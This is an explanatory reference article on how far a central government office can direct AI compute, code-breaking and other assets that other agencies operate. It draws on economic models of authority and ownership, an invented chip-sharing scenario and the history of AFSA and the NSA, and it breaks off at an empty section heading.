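# Can a central body direct military and intelligence technology that other agencies operate?

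## What does it mean to direct an asset that another agency operates?

Governments often put one office in charge of a technology while the machines, staff and contracts stay with several other organisations. A central body is an office, committee or agency charged with governing an asset across those organisations. An operating agency is the organisation whose staff run the asset from day to day. The United States has tried this arrangement for code-breaking, satellites, nuclear weapons and intelligence, and is now trying it for artificial intelligence (AI). In October 2026, President Trump chose his Director of National Intelligence to lead a task force that will coordinate federal AI work, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). In each case, the people who run the asset work for another organisation, and it is unclear how far the central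 body can decide what they do with it.

### The assets, and why governments want one body over them

Most of these technologies are dual-use, meaning that the equipment, software or capacity has both civilian and military or intelligence uses. A satellite camera can photograph wheat fields or missile silos. AI is unusually dual-use because the same model can summarise medical papers and intercepted messages without being rebuilt.

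A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Developers train these models and users run them on compute, which means the chips, the data centres that hold them and the electricity that powers them. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a directive on AI for military and intelligence agencies, gives the closest official account of compute. Its hardware layer of AI includes chips, servers, storage, cloud services and networking.

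Model access is the permission and the technical means to use a model. The maker can host the model on its own computers and let officials reach it over a network, or it can install a copy on government systems, including secret ones with no link to the internet. ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* describes one channel of access, GenAI.mil, a hub for AI models that the Pentagon opened in December 2025. (Federal agencies have had to use the term "super intelligence" for AI since September 2026.) Access and compute depend on each other, so an agency with a licence for a model but no chips on its secret network cannot run the model there.

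Putting one body in charge could save money and avoid repeated work. Secure computing is expensive, and agencies that buy separately must each buy enough for their busiest month. Two agencies that each need 5,000 chips at their peak, in different months, will buy a total of 10,000; if they shared, 6,000 or 7,000 might be enough. A single buyer can also bargain harder with a handful of suppliers, and a single set of tests spares each agency from examining the same model again. The number of offices involved is another reason for central direction. Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide for technical experts considering government work, identifies roles for six cabinet departments, as well as the White House, the intelligence agencies and the federal personnel office. The case against a central body is that operating agencies know their own missions better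 than any coordinator does, and that a central body's mistakes affect every agency at once.

A few American organisations appear throughout. The Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration has renamed the Department of War) contains the armed services and the National Security Agency (NSA). The armed services are the Army, Navy, Air Force, Marine Corps and Space Force, which recruit and equip forces and run most US military assets. The NSA intercepts foreign communications and protects secret government networks. According to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*, the Director of National Intelligence heads the group of agencies known as the intelligence community and coordinates their work. That community includes the NSA and the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), which gathers and analyses intelligence from abroad. The Department of Energy is responsible for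 the nuclear weapons laboratories and some of the world's most powerful supercomputers.

### Owning, holding, tasking and paying

Different organisations can be "in charge" of the same asset in different ways at the same time. Ownership is legal title. Custody is physical possession, with the ability to keep others from using the asset. Operational control is the power to assign tasks to an asset and direct its use, whoever owns, staffs or maintains it. Tasking, the core of operational control, means directing what the asset does next and in what order of priority. Still other offices may fund the asset or set standards for it.

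The US military has had to define these relations carefully because its services raise forces that other commanders then use. A combatant command, such as US Central Command, is a joint headquarters for a region or a function. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* gives the example of Naval Forces Central Command, which belongs to the Navy but is subordinate to the head of Central Command. The Navy trains and pays the sailors in that force, while Central Command decides where they go.

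The Department of Defense's *DOD Dictionary of Military and Associated Terms* (2021) distinguishes operational control from administrative control. Operational control is the authority to organise and employ forces, assign tasks, designate objectives and give whatever direction the mission requires. Administrative control is authority over administration and support. For a data centre, the holder of operational control would decide which jobs run and which wait, while the holder of administrative control would hire the technicians, pay the electricity bill and replace failed chips. *Joint Staff Organization*, an Army training text, describes a narrower grade, tactical control, as detailed and usually local direction of movements for a particular task, with no say over organisation or supply.

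Even operational control has limits. According to the U.S. Army's *Understanding OPCON*, joint doctrine does not support many officers' belief that operational control lets a commander break up a borrowed unit. The AI equivalent would be an office that may choose which jobs run on a cluster of chips but may not move a quarter of the cluster to another building.

One agency can have custody of an asset that another plans to use. The Maritime Administration, a civilian agency, acquires and maintains the ships of the National Defense Reserve Fleet for use in a mobilisation or an emergency, and the Department of Defense dictionary describes the older cargo ships and tankers as being in that agency's custody. Military planners can count on these ships but depend on civilians to maintain them. The Department of Energy similarly relies on independent operators to run its laboratories, which Horizon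 notes were the first to host frontier models in classified settings.

AI often involves a third party, the company that supplies it. Vinh X. Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that the "national security enterprise runs on AI infrastructure it does not own." Cloud companies built the compute, and AI companies built the models. So the agency that a central body regards as the operator may itself be only a customer of the firm whose machines it uses.

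The head of a U.S. combatant command has a strong position by the standards of central bodies, but does not control most of the money or all decisions about officers' careers. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, the commander can direct and employ the forces that the services assign to the command, while the services remain responsible for administering and supporting them. The command gets a separate budget proposal only for such things as joint exercises, training, contingencies and selected operations. No officer can normally take a post directly below the commander without the commander's agreement, although the Secretary of Defense can waive that requirement. The commander can suspend an officer from duty, but can only recommend a reassignment.

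The same law also provides for a much weaker role. The Secretary of Defense may make the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officer, responsible for overseeing the combatant commands. This oversight allows the Chairman to watch and advise but confers no command authority.

Standard-setting, finally, means writing rules that every operator must follow. Under NSPM-11, the Pentagon, acting through the head of the NSA, and the Director of National Intelligence must produce standard methods for testing AI systems. An office with that job can affect how carefully an agency uses a model, but setting standards does not let it choose what the agency uses the model for or make the agency lend its chips to another agency.

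### Five powers and one test

The cases that follow therefore compare central bodies by five powers, since their titles would tell us little: the power to see how an asset is used, to fund or defund it, to assign its tasks, to halt it, and to appoint or remove those who run it. This list is original to this reference. It borrows from the military definitions, but no statute or manual has it in this form, and one could reasonably draw the lines elsewhere. It leaves out ownership, custody and standard-setting because they matter here through the powers they bring. An owner who can neither inspect nor stop a machine has little beyond legal title, while an agency with custody can usually switch it off.

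A central body may also have formal authority, the right to decide under a law, order or charter, without real authority, which is effective control over what is decided. Economists have modelled why the two are sometimes separated. Drafters sometimes create this gap with a savings clause, a provision that leaves existing agency powers intact. NSPM-11 has one, under which nothing in the memorandum impairs the authority that the law grants to a department or its head. If a statute lets an agency head decide how to use a data centre, a coordinator whose mandate rests on such a memorandum cannot cite it to overrule that decision.

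A merger is consolidation in practice if it lets the central body change what an asset does even when the agency operating it objects. Changing charters, titles or reporting lines while leaving the operating agencies in control is consolidation on paper.

The objection matters because an agency's compliance is no evidence of control if it wanted to do what the centre asked anyway. Years of smooth cooperation may mean that the central body is powerful and that agencies have stopped resisting when they expect to lose. They may equally mean that the central body has learned to ask only for what the agencies will grant. These look alike from outside, so recorded quarrels are better evidence than organisation charts or annual reports. The test also doesn't show whether the centre ought to win, since a central body can pass it by forcing through a foolish decision.

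### An invented case: 10,000 chips

Suppose a signals agency runs a data centre with 10,000 AI chips, and a central compute office has promised 2,000 of them to a mapping agency for 30 days. On the morning the mapping job is due to start, an emergency leaves the signals agency with a large volume of intercepted messages to analyse, and it wants every chip. The new work will take 100,000 chip-days, where a chip-day is one chip running for one day.

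| Chips for the emergency | Chips for the mapping job meanwhile | Emergency work takes | Mapping job finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0 | 10 days | 10 days late |
| 9,000 | 1,000 | about 11 days | 5 to 6 days late |
| 8,000 | 2,000 | 12.5 days | on time |

The arithmetic assumes that both jobs divide evenly among the chips, which real jobs rarely do, and that the signals agency can postpone its routine work. The right choice depends on what the two jobs are for, and a sensible compute office might well give up all 10,000. Suppose the office chooses the middle row and the signals agency refuses.

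If the office cannot see how the data centre's chips are being used, it probably learns of the refusal only when the mapping agency calls to ask why its job has not started. It has only the signals agency's word that the emergency needs every chip, and that agency can decline to explain because the work is secret. With live usage records, the office would know within minutes which jobs hold which chips. It might find 1,500 chips still busy with routine work that could wait. This would strengthen the office's case, but the chips would stay on that work until somebody reassigned them.

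Control of the budget gives an office influence on a different timescale. The office can tell the signals agency that next year's expansion depends on keeping this year's promises, or it can rent 1,000 chips elsewhere for the mapping agency, if a supplier has secure ones to spare. But during a ten-day emergency, it can hardly take back chips that the signals agency has already bought. Without a budget, the office can't threaten to withhold the expansion, and it has to ask another department to pay for the rented chips.

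The power to assign tasks bears most directly on the dispute. If the office has this power, it can order the 9,000–1,000 split, and the signals agency has a duty to carry it out. Otherwise, the promise to the mapping agency was only a request. But someone has to enter the order in the scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to chips. If only signals agency employees have passwords, the office has the right to assign tasks but depends on those employees to enter them. If the office's own staff can set the queue, they can start the mapping job that morning.

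Halting jobs is a cruder power. An office that has it could stop the emergency work on 1,000 chips, but the chips would sit idle unless the office could also assign them the mapping job. The office would also have to answer for interrupting urgent intelligence work if something went wrong, so it may never dare to use the power in a dispute about sharing. The threat may still get the signals agency to negotiate. An office that cannot halt jobs can only protest while the agency's jobs run to the end, which would matter far more if the problem were a dangerous model rather than a broken promise.

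Power over appointments helps the compute office mainly by making the data centre's director less likely to refuse an order, because the director owes the post to the office and hopes for another. Replacing a director who had already refused would take longer than the emergency lasts. If the office has no say over the post, a director whose whole career lies inside the signals agency has every reason to side with that agency, and the office can do little except complain to the director's superiors.

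The compute office passes the test if 1,000 chips move to the mapping job while the signals agency still objects. The result is less clear if the chips move only after the president telephones the head of the signals agency. The president clearly had control that day, but whether the compute office had any depends on whether it can count on the same call next time, and on whether the signals agency, expecting the call, gives way before the president has to make it.

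## Why would agencies not follow a central body that has formal authority?

The signals agency in the invented case openly refused to give up its chips, but an agency can also get its way without refusing. It may know so much more about the asset that the central body approves whatever it proposes. Or it may hold the asset when something happens that no rule covers. Economists have built models of both situations. Political scientists have paid more attention to what agencies want and to who writes the charters of the bodies set over them.

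### A centre that knows too little to overrule

A superior can always reverse a subordinate's decision, but has little reason to if the subordinate knows far more and wants roughly the same things. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) uses this difference in knowledge to explain why shareholders have limited control over a company's board, why top executives may dominate the board, and why those executives often approve whatever the divisions below them propose.

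In their model, a centre and an agency can carry out one of several projects, or none. For the compute office, a project might be one way of sharing out chips for a month. At the start neither side can tell the projects apart, and some are so bad that doing nothing is better than choosing blindly. Each side investigates, and learns either everything about the projects or nothing. If the centre has learned, it picks its own favourite, whatever the agency recommends. If only the agency has learned, it recommends its favourite and the centre accepts, because an imperfect project is better than none. If neither has learned, they don't carry out any project.

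The payoffs to the centre (the "principal", P) and to the agency (the "agent", A) are:

u_P = E·B + (1−E)·e·α·B − g_P(E)

u_A = E·β·b + (1−E)·e·b − g_A(e)

- E is the probability that the centre learns about the projects, and e is the probability that the agency does.
- B is what the centre gains from its own favourite project. The agency gains b from its favourite, perhaps as easier work or better careers.
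- α is the share of B that the centre can expect if the agency's favourite goes ahead, and β is the share of b that the agency can expect if the centre's favourite does. Both lie between 0 and 1, and they measure how well the two sides' interests agree.
- g_P(E) and g_A(e) are the costs of investigating, which climb ever more steeply as either side approaches certainty.

If E is 0.2 and e is 0.7, the centre really decides 20% of cases and the agency decides 56% (0.8 × 0.7). Suppose the centre then hires analysts, which raises E to 0.5. The agency will get its way less often, so it has less reason to investigate, and e falls to 0.5.

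| Out of 100 decisions | Centre decides | Agency decides | Nobody knows enough to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| E = 0.2, e = 0.7 | 20 | 56 | 24 |
| E = 0.5, if e had stayed at 0.7 | 50 | 35 | 15 |
| E = 0.5, e = 0.5 | 50 | 25 | 25 |

The centre makes 30 more decisions. The agency would have made 21 of them, and nobody would have known enough to make the other 9. But because the agency loses interest, another 10 decisions that it would have made are now not made at all. Whether the centre gains overall depends on α. Excluding the cost of the analysts, its payoff changes from (0.2 + 0.56α)B to (0.5 + 0.25α)B. If α is 0.5, the payoff rises from 0.48B to 0.625B. If the two sides agree perfectly (α = 1), it falls slightly, from 0.76B to 0.75B, and the centre must also pay the analysts.

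The formal right to decide changes the outcome only when the central body and the agency both know enough to choose and prefer different projects. With the original figures, both are well informed in 0.2 × 0.7, or 14%, of cases. In the other 86%, the outcome would be the same if the agency held the formal right.

An agency may also have good reason to keep the central body uninformed. Aghion and Tirole show that a subordinate gains from sharing what it knows only if the fraction of its own best payoff that it expects from its superior's choice is greater than its chance of finding that best option itself. An agency with a 70% chance of finding its best option would want to help the compute office learn only if it expected the office's choices to give it more than 70% of the benefit its own would.

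Several circumstances increase an agency's real authority while the centre keeps the formal right to decide. A centre that supervises many agencies can investigate each one less thoroughly. Supervising that many can still be a sensible choice, because subordinates can trust that an overloaded centre will be too busy to interfere, and in the model the best-run organisations are always somewhat overloaded. Urgency also helps the agency, because the centre has less time to check a proposal before approving it. An agency with several superiors may be able to play them off against each other, but any one of them may also veto its plans.

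The model can also cover a centre that lets the agency start work without permission but keeps the right to stop it later. Stopping work causes large losses, so the centre does it only when letting the work continue would cause even larger ones. The right to stop work therefore gives the centre some protection against large errors but little influence over ordinary ones.

This argument applies to decisions whose right answer nobody knows in advance. Where everyone can recognise the offence beforehand, as with embezzlement or tax cheating, Aghion and Tirole accept the usual conclusion that more checking makes people behave better. A central body should therefore expect inspections to help it enforce a ban on putting secret data on unapproved systems, but if it inspects closely when dividing chips among unpredictable missions, it may receive fewer good proposals.

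In the model, no agency disobeys an order, so a central body that knows what it wants gets it. The theory can therefore explain why a central body rarely overrules an agency, but not why an agency ignores an order.

### Who decides what the agreement left out

An agreement to lend 2,000 chips for 30 days can't list every emergency. Residual control is the right to decide whatever an agreement leaves open, and Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, treat it as the essence of ownership. In their simplest example, a publisher orders a fixed number of copies from a printer and then finds that a second run would be profitable. The contract doesn't mention a second run, so the owner of the press decides whether to print it.

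Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, define ownership as the power to keep other people from using an asset, which is close to custody. They use a luxury yacht to show how this power affects the people who work with the asset. A chef can spend 100 now to learn a cuisine that will be worth 240 to one rich customer, but only aboard this yacht. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef will have to split the 240 with both the skipper and the customer, and his share of 80 will not cover the cost. If the customer owns it, the chef will split the 240 with the customer alone, because the skipper is easy to replace, and his share of 120 will cover the cost. The staff of the signals agency's data centre would similarly learn that agency's systems and serve its priorities, because the agency decides whether they keep their passwords, and a compute office with only an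 agreement does not.

Residual control should matter most in a crisis, since a crisis is often something the drafters failed to foresee. The two models do not show this, because they assume that the parties renegotiate without difficulty once they see what has happened, so the asset still goes to its best use. The printer would run the extra copies if paid to do so. Ownership affects how the parties divide the gain, and therefore how much each was willing to invest beforehand. But two agencies in a ten-day emergency have little time to bargain, and the mapping agency may have nothing to offer. If they reach no deal, the agency with custody keeps the chips.

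Taking over the asset does not always solve the problem. Hart (2017), in *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, describes a power plant owner who depends on the coal mine next door and wants coal with less ash. If he buys the mine, he can order cleaner coal and dismiss a manager who refuses to supply it. But if nobody else can run the mine, the manager can demand a huge pay rise for obeying, and the owner has gained little. A central body would have the same problem if it took over the data centre but still needed the signals agency's engineers. Grossman and Hart also point out that a new owner cannot convincingly promise to interfere only when interference is useful, because residual control covers the matters that nobody could specify in a contract. People who expect interference have less reason to improve the asset.

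Drafters can write an agreement so that control shifts under specified conditions. Hart cites start-up contracts that give investors control of the board if earnings or net worth fall below a set level. A compute agreement could likewise give the central office control of the scheduler once a named official declares an emergency.

The theory has lost some of its standing, even with its founders. According to an essay on the economics website VoxEU, Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole showed in 1999 that gaps in a contract need not matter. The parties can agree in advance how to divide the value of whatever turns up, as long as some procedure gets them to report that value truthfully. Hart and Moore later acknowledged that their approach was poorly suited to studying the inside of organisations, because people who can always bargain to an efficient result don't need a hierarchy. Hart then studied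 how people react when a superior takes back authority they thought was theirs. They feel wronged and put in less effort. Maskin and Tirole's criticism probably applies less to agencies than to companies, because agencies can't easily price an intelligence mission or pay each other for giving one up.

### When divisions coordinate better by themselves

*When Does Coordination Require Centralization?* (Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek, 2008) shows that a central body with good information and custody of the asset should not always make the decisions, even when coordination between agencies matters a great deal.

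Their model has two divisions. Each has local conditions, θ, that only its own manager can observe, and each needs a decision, d. The profit of division 1 is:

π₁ = K₁ − (d₁ − θ₁)² − δ(d₁ − d₂)²

Division 1 can earn at most K₁. It loses (d₁ − θ₁)² if its decision, d₁, does not suit its local conditions, θ₁, and δ(d₁ − d₂)² if its decision does not match the other division's, d₂, where δ measures how much coordination matters. Each manager gives weight λ, between ½ and 1, to his own division's profits and 1 − λ to the other's. Headquarters cares about both equally. It can make both decisions after hearing from the managers, or let them talk to each other and decide for themselves. In either case, the managers cannot prove their claims about their local conditions.

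Suppose the two divisions' conditions call for decisions of 10 and 0, and δ measures how much coordination matters. A fully informed headquarters would choose 10 and 0 if δ were 0, 6 and 4 if it were 1, and about 5.1 and 4.9 if it were 10. A manager who needs 10 expects this compromise, so he exaggerates. Headquarters knows this and discounts what he says, so only vague information gets through. As coordination matters more, headquarters pushes the decisions closer to the middle, and the managers exaggerate more to it. But they exaggerate less to each other, because each pays more attention to what the other is likely to do.

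By the paper's formulas, a manager who gives 60% of the weight to his own division wants to exaggerate his conditions to both headquarters and the other manager. When δ, the importance of coordination, is 1, he would like headquarters to believe that his conditions are 12.5% more extreme than they are, and the other manager to believe that they are 26% more extreme. When δ is 10, the figures are 19% and 21%. Managers always tell headquarters more of the truth than they tell each other, but the difference shrinks as coordination becomes more important.

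The divisions' decisions always suit local conditions better than headquarters' decisions but are always less well coordinated. If the managers' partiality to their own divisions (λ) is no more than 17/28, or about 61%, the better local fit is worth more than the lost coordination, however important coordination is (δ). Headquarters should take over only if λ is above that level and coordination matters enough.

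With λ at 60% and δ at 1, leaving the decisions with the divisions reduces the expected loss by less than half a per cent compared with centralising them. If the managers care only about their own divisions, centralising reduces the expected loss by 8%. On these figures, centralising two cooperative divisions does much less harm than leaving two selfish ones alone.

Companies have some power to change λ, the weight managers give to their own division's results. General Motors once paid its division managers a share of their own divisions' profits, which could reward them for harming the company. It later tied their bonuses to the whole company's results as well, and brought engineers from different divisions together in a committee that had no authority over them. Alonso and colleagues also report that at the oil company BP, managers who ran their own units very well but did little for others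 tended to stop being promoted. A central body that influences promotions across several agencies might likewise get them to coordinate more without issuing more orders.

Kellogg Insight (2008), a business school's magazine, introduced the research with the dispute over whether America needed a Director of National Intelligence. One member of Congress wanted the post to improve coordination, while a military consultant thought some competition among intelligence agencies was healthy. The model fits such agencies imperfectly because it assumes that headquarters is impartial and that everyone carries out its decisions. In the model, the case for central control is stronger if one division can act first and force the other to adjust. An agency with custody of the chips could do this by filling the queue.

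### What agencies want, and who designs the centre

The economists assume that an agency's aims differ from the centre's, and the political scientist James Q. Wilson offered a reason why. Ellison (1995), in *A conceptual framework for analyzing bureaucratic politics and autonomy*, quotes his view that agencies want autonomy above all, more than bigger budgets, new powers or extra staff. Wilson used "autonomy" to mean undisputed jurisdiction over a field, with few rivals and few political constraints. An agency will therefore defend its critical tasks, the work its staff exist to do, even while its organisation chart changes.

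Ellison gives the example of the US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and other waterworks. After a 1969 environmental law, the Corps adopted environmental goals, set up new units and let citizens take part in its decisions. Yet a study published ten years later found that it was still developing water resources much as before, though some new projects were delayed or modified.

Other scholars think that agencies mainly want to grow. The economist Anthony Downs argued that they seek more money, staff and responsibilities while trying to avoid accountability. Ellison replies that new responsibilities bring new overseers, and that an agency which avoids its overseers loses useful allies. That reply isn't conclusive, since an agency might accept more oversight in exchange for doubling in size. The desires for growth and independence are also hard to tell apart, because a signals agency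 that keeps all 10,000 chips protects both its size and its independence. Better evidence would come from an agency that had to choose between them, for instance one whose budget would grow if it let the compute office set its queue.

An agency with its own income has less need to make such choices. According to Ellison, the Los Angeles water board keeps its revenues in a separate fund and can spend them without the city council's approval. A central body's power to defund such an agency would give it little influence.

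Autonomy can also affect how strong a central body is when it is created. Amy Zegart, in *Flawed by Design*, argues that the CIA, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the National Security Council, the president's forum for foreign and military policy, were all weak from the start. Frequent elections, divided powers and the need for compromise gave Congress little incentive to build an effective system, and departments that stood to lose from the new bodies had strong reason to keep them weak. On this view, a savings clause is to be expected when the operating agencies help write the charter.

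The argument has three weaknesses. All three bodies took their legal form from the National Security Act of 1947, so they are closer to one case than to three. Weak designs also do not always last. Congress strengthened the combatant commanders in 1986 over the services' objections. Finally, a savings clause in a presidential memorandum may not be a concession to anyone, since statutes would prevail over the memorandum even without the clause.

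### How the cases could tell these theories apart

Nearly all of these accounts can explain why a central body fails to get its way, so the details of a failure are more useful than the failure itself for working out which account applies.

| Theory | What the cases should show | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Formal and real authority | Central bodies gain control as they gain their own information, and lose it when they are overloaded or hurried. | A well-informed centre with the formal right to decide keeps losing, or an ignorant one regularly overrules agencies. |
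| Residual control | In situations that no agreement covers, whoever can shut others out of the asset prevails. | Agencies with custody give way in a crisis to a centre that has only an agreement, or a transfer of custody changes nothing. |
| Coordination and local adaptation | Agencies whose leaders gain from joint success coordinate well without a centre; strongly partial ones do not. | Agencies with shared incentives fail to coordinate until a centre takes over their decisions. |
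| Agency autonomy | Agencies fight hardest over their critical tasks and give up marginal ones easily. | An agency trades control of a critical task for a larger budget. |
| Weakness by design | Charters are weakest where the operating agencies helped to write them. | The operating agencies help to write a strong charter, or a body with a weak one gains control without new powers. |

These predictions cover only the direction of each effect, since nobody has measured α or λ for a real intelligence agency. Real authority is also hard to measure. Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often superiors overrule subordinates, but they warn that subordinates hold back proposals they expect to be rejected. They also suggest looking at whose favor other people seek. If companies and other agencies take their requests for chips to the signals agency rather than to the compute office, the signals agency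 presumably makes the decisions.

The most informative cases will be those where a central body gained one power without another. Suppose an office gets live usage records but not custody of the technology. If it mainly lacked information, it should become much stronger. If custody matters more, it should do better on ordinary days but still lose disputes with agencies in emergencies. American code-breaking allows this kind of comparison, because two successive central bodies dealt with much the same operating agencies under different charters.

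## What happened when American code-breaking was put under one agency?

American code-breaking was put under the Armed Forces Security Agency (AFSA), founded in 1949, and then under the NSA, which replaced it in 1952. Before either existed, the Army and Navy shared an officer called the Coordinator of Joint Operations. All three depended on listening stations and processing centres for communications intelligence, the interception and reading of foreign messages. Radio operators at the stations recorded the signals. The stations had to be fairly near the transmitters, so they were scattered across the world, and soldiers, sailors and airmen ran them. Most of the messages then went to processing centres around Washington, where analysts broke the codes and translated the text. A central body could take over the processing centres fairly easily, but the stations were much harder to detach from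 the services.

### A coordinator without the power to direct

The Army and Navy had broken codes separately throughout the Second World War. In August 1945 the heads of both services agreed to merge their processing work, according to Burns (2005) in *The Quest for Cryptologic Centralization and the Establishment of NSA*, one of the NSA's own histories. Three weeks later the Navy backed out, arguing that it needed complete control over the intelligence its commanders used. There were still reasons to merge. Both services expected budget cuts, and a planned intelligence-sharing agreement with Britain assumed that each country had some central control over its code-breaking.

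The Army and Navy compromised in April 1946 on the Joint Operating Plan. Their code-breaking organisations stayed independent, and a coordinator divided some of the work between them. The Army's negotiator had wanted to call the post "Director" but accepted "Coordinator".

The coordinator was always the head of one of the two organisations, and the post changed hands every year. He divided processing work between the services to avoid duplication, and he controlled interception for "joint" targets, roughly those that were neither strictly military nor strictly naval. Each service set all other tasks for its own stations. The services never agreed on which targets were joint or how many people each should contribute to them. Disputes went to a board that could act only unanimously, so either service could block a decision.

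According to Burns, the plan still achieved a good deal. Army and Navy analysts worked together on some problems, both organisations shifted their focus from Germany and Japan to the Soviet Union, and the agreement with Britain went ahead. But both services wanted these results, so the results are poor evidence of whether the coordinator could have overruled either one.

### An agency with processing centres but few stations

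In 1948 the Air Force, newly independent of the Army, set up a third code-breaking organisation. The Secretary of Defense, James Forrestal, did not want to pay for the same work three times. He appointed a board to study a merger, but its members disagreed. The Army wanted a single agency, while the Navy and Air Force preferred something close to the existing plan. Forrestal's successor, Louis Johnson, sided with the Army. The Air Force's chief of staff then changed his vote, apparently after being assured that each service could keep its own organisation. On 20 May 1949 Johnson ordered the creation of the Armed Forces Security Agency (AFSA) under the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the committee of service heads. The Joint Chiefs chose Rear Admiral Earl Stone as its first director, although he had signed the board's majority report against a merger.

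Within about six months, the Army and Navy had handed over their Washington processing centres to AFSA, with the analysts and machines, but they kept the listening stations. Johnson's charter let AFSA direct the "fixed" stations but excluded the "mobile" ones, which were meant to support commanders in the field. Navy officers foresaw trouble and asked Johnson's adviser to remove the distinction, but he refused.

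The Air Force then declared that all its stations were mobile. It called nearly all of its intercept units "Radio Squadrons, Mobile", however permanent they were, according to the NSA historian David Hatch. The Army let AFSA assign tasks to its mobile stations, but except in emergencies the orders had to go through intermediate headquarters, which slowed them down. Only the Navy raised no obstacles. Burns finds that Stone controlled fewer intercept positions than the coordinator had before him, even though Stone ran an agency with its own staff and buildings.

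The Joint Chiefs weakened AFSA further before it had begun full operations. By September 1949 they had given authority over its policies and operating plans to a council of service representatives. Stone chaired the council, but it could act on important matters only by unanimous vote, which gave each operating agency a veto over the body that was supposed to direct it.

AFSA had no independent funding either. Its money came from what Congress had already appropriated for the services' code-breaking organisations, so, as Hatch points out, it became a fourth organisation competing for the same scarce budget. AFSA also relied on the services for communications. According to Howe's *The Early History of NSA*, they provided all the channels it needed for daily work with Britain, and it was a tenant on one Army and one Navy site.

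Two disputes show how little control Stone had over the services' processing. In September 1950 he proposed that AFSA direct their field processing. The Army and Air Force refused, and he shelved the proposal because he expected to lose before the Joint Chiefs. That November he protested to the Joint Chiefs that an Air Force plan for a large processing centre in Texas breached AFSA's charter. They never ruled. The Air Force cancelled the plan, perhaps partly because of his protest, but soon announced other major processing centres.

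The Navy, which had opposed the merger, supported Stone in the first quarrel. It had given up its own processing centre and believed that its most important targets needed the machines and expertise of a large one, so a weak AFSA would now hurt it. The Air Force, by contrast, had handed over almost nothing, and the Army could do much of its combat work in the field. This fits the theory of residual control, in which transferring an asset changes what each side gains from cooperating. Personalities may also have mattered. Burns attributes the Army's loss of enthusiasm mainly to the reassignment of the general who had championed the merger.

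### The argument over Korea

Senior American commanders became dissatisfied with AFSA soon after the Korean War began in June 1950. They had read high-level German and Japanese messages in the Second World War, and they expected similar intelligence this time. When they didn't get it, Hatch writes, they "erroneously concluded" that AFSA was doing its job badly. He thinks AFSA produced good intelligence on a wide range of targets.

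Other NSA historians are less generous. Howe judges that the strategic intelligence from intercepted messages was worse than in the Second World War, and Burns considers the overall contribution far below the wartime standard. All three wrote for the agency that inherited AFSA's staff, so none is disinterested. Their accounts are compatible if AFSA did competent work on many targets but produced little intelligence on the ones that mattered most to commanders in Korea.

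Much of the shortfall probably did not come from a lack of authority. Before the invasion, North Korea appeared in the fifteenth of 16 items on the government's list of secondary intelligence needs. AFSA had no Korean linguists or dictionaries. A search that spring had collected 220 enciphered messages, but analysts could not agree that they were North Korean until the war had started. Even with control of every station, AFSA would probably have been unprepared, because its customers had asked for so little on Korea. In the autumn of 1951, the North Koreans adopted more sophisticated codes.

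Some of the best results came from work that the services controlled. Small teams near the front listened to enemy voice radio and warned American units of imminent artillery fire or infantry attacks. There were seven of these teams by October 1951 and ten by June 1952. Their success supports the services' argument that commanders should control the interception their troops immediately depend on.

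Duplication is much better evidence against AFSA's charter. In April 1951 two AFSA officials reported from the Far East that AFSA, the Army and the Air Force were duplicating each other's work on North Korea. They recommended that the Army and Air Force also divide certain Soviet and Chinese targets between them. Burns records that the duplication continued until March 1952. A central body with the power to assign tasks could have ordered the division in a day, although it might have divided the work badly.

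The civilian agencies, the State Department and the CIA, complained instead that they had no reliable way to get their requests to AFSA, which was more responsive to the military services. An Air Force general later replied that they had failed to use the channels open to them because they wanted a "revolution". Both had opposed AFSA from the beginning, which supports his view of what they wanted.

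### Who could give orders after 1952

President Truman ordered a review in December 1951 at the urging of Walter Bedell Smith, the Director of Central Intelligence. George Brownell, a New York lawyer, led the review committee. Its other members came from the State Department, the CIA and the office of the Secretary of Defense. The State Department and CIA provided the staff, and the committee worked at the CIA. The services and the Joint Chiefs complained that they had no seat.

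The Brownell Committee's June 1952 report concluded, according to Burns, that the country had four associated code-breaking agencies, and that one of them, AFSA, did only what the other three would accept. The council of service representatives in effect controlled AFSA, and the director had to spend much of his energy on "cajolery, negotiation, and compromise". Station HYPO, a website on naval code-breaking, reports that the committee also found that the national board for communications intelligence lacked the authority to stop duplication.

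The committee recommended giving AFSA's director operational and technical control over all the services' interception and processing. It wanted to remove the Joint Chiefs from the chain of command, abolish the council, and give the director a higher rank and a term of at least four years. But it left the services to run the stations, because nobody else had the people to do it, and to control close intelligence support to troops in the field.

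Truman adopted most of this. On 24 October 1952 the National Security Council (1952) issued a revised directive that placed all the country's resources for collecting and producing communications intelligence under the operational and technical control of the NSA's director. He was normally to send instructions through the heads of the services, but he could also issue task assignments "direct to any operating elements" under his control. His instructions were "mandatory, subject only to appeal to the Secretary of Defense".

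AFSA's director had needed the consent of every service before he could act on disputed questions of policy. Under this wording, the director could act first, and a service that objected had to persuade the Secretary of Defense to overrule him. The directive leaves open whether a unit had to obey while an appeal was pending, which could matter a great deal when a target transmits for only a few hours.

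The directive also changed who decided what counted as support to troops. Under AFSA's charter, a service could remove a station from central control by calling it mobile. The new directive required the director to delegate control of some stations for close support, but he decided for which periods and tasks. Burns regards this clause as a serious dilution of central authority. It gave the services something to bargain with, but it was a much smaller concession than AFSA's exclusion of mobile stations, because the director now decided the details that the directive left open.

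The directive's savings clauses were also narrow. They protected the FBI's responsibilities for internal security and each department's right to make its own final evaluation of intelligence, but neither allowed a service to refuse a task assigned to a listening station.

This history fits the predictions drawn from Zegart's work. The services helped to shape AFSA's charter and weakened it again within months. They had no part in Brownell's report, and the NSA's charter was much stronger. But this is only one comparison, and the civilian officials who led the review had their own reasons for wanting to end military control.

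### Did the NSA start with the same resources?

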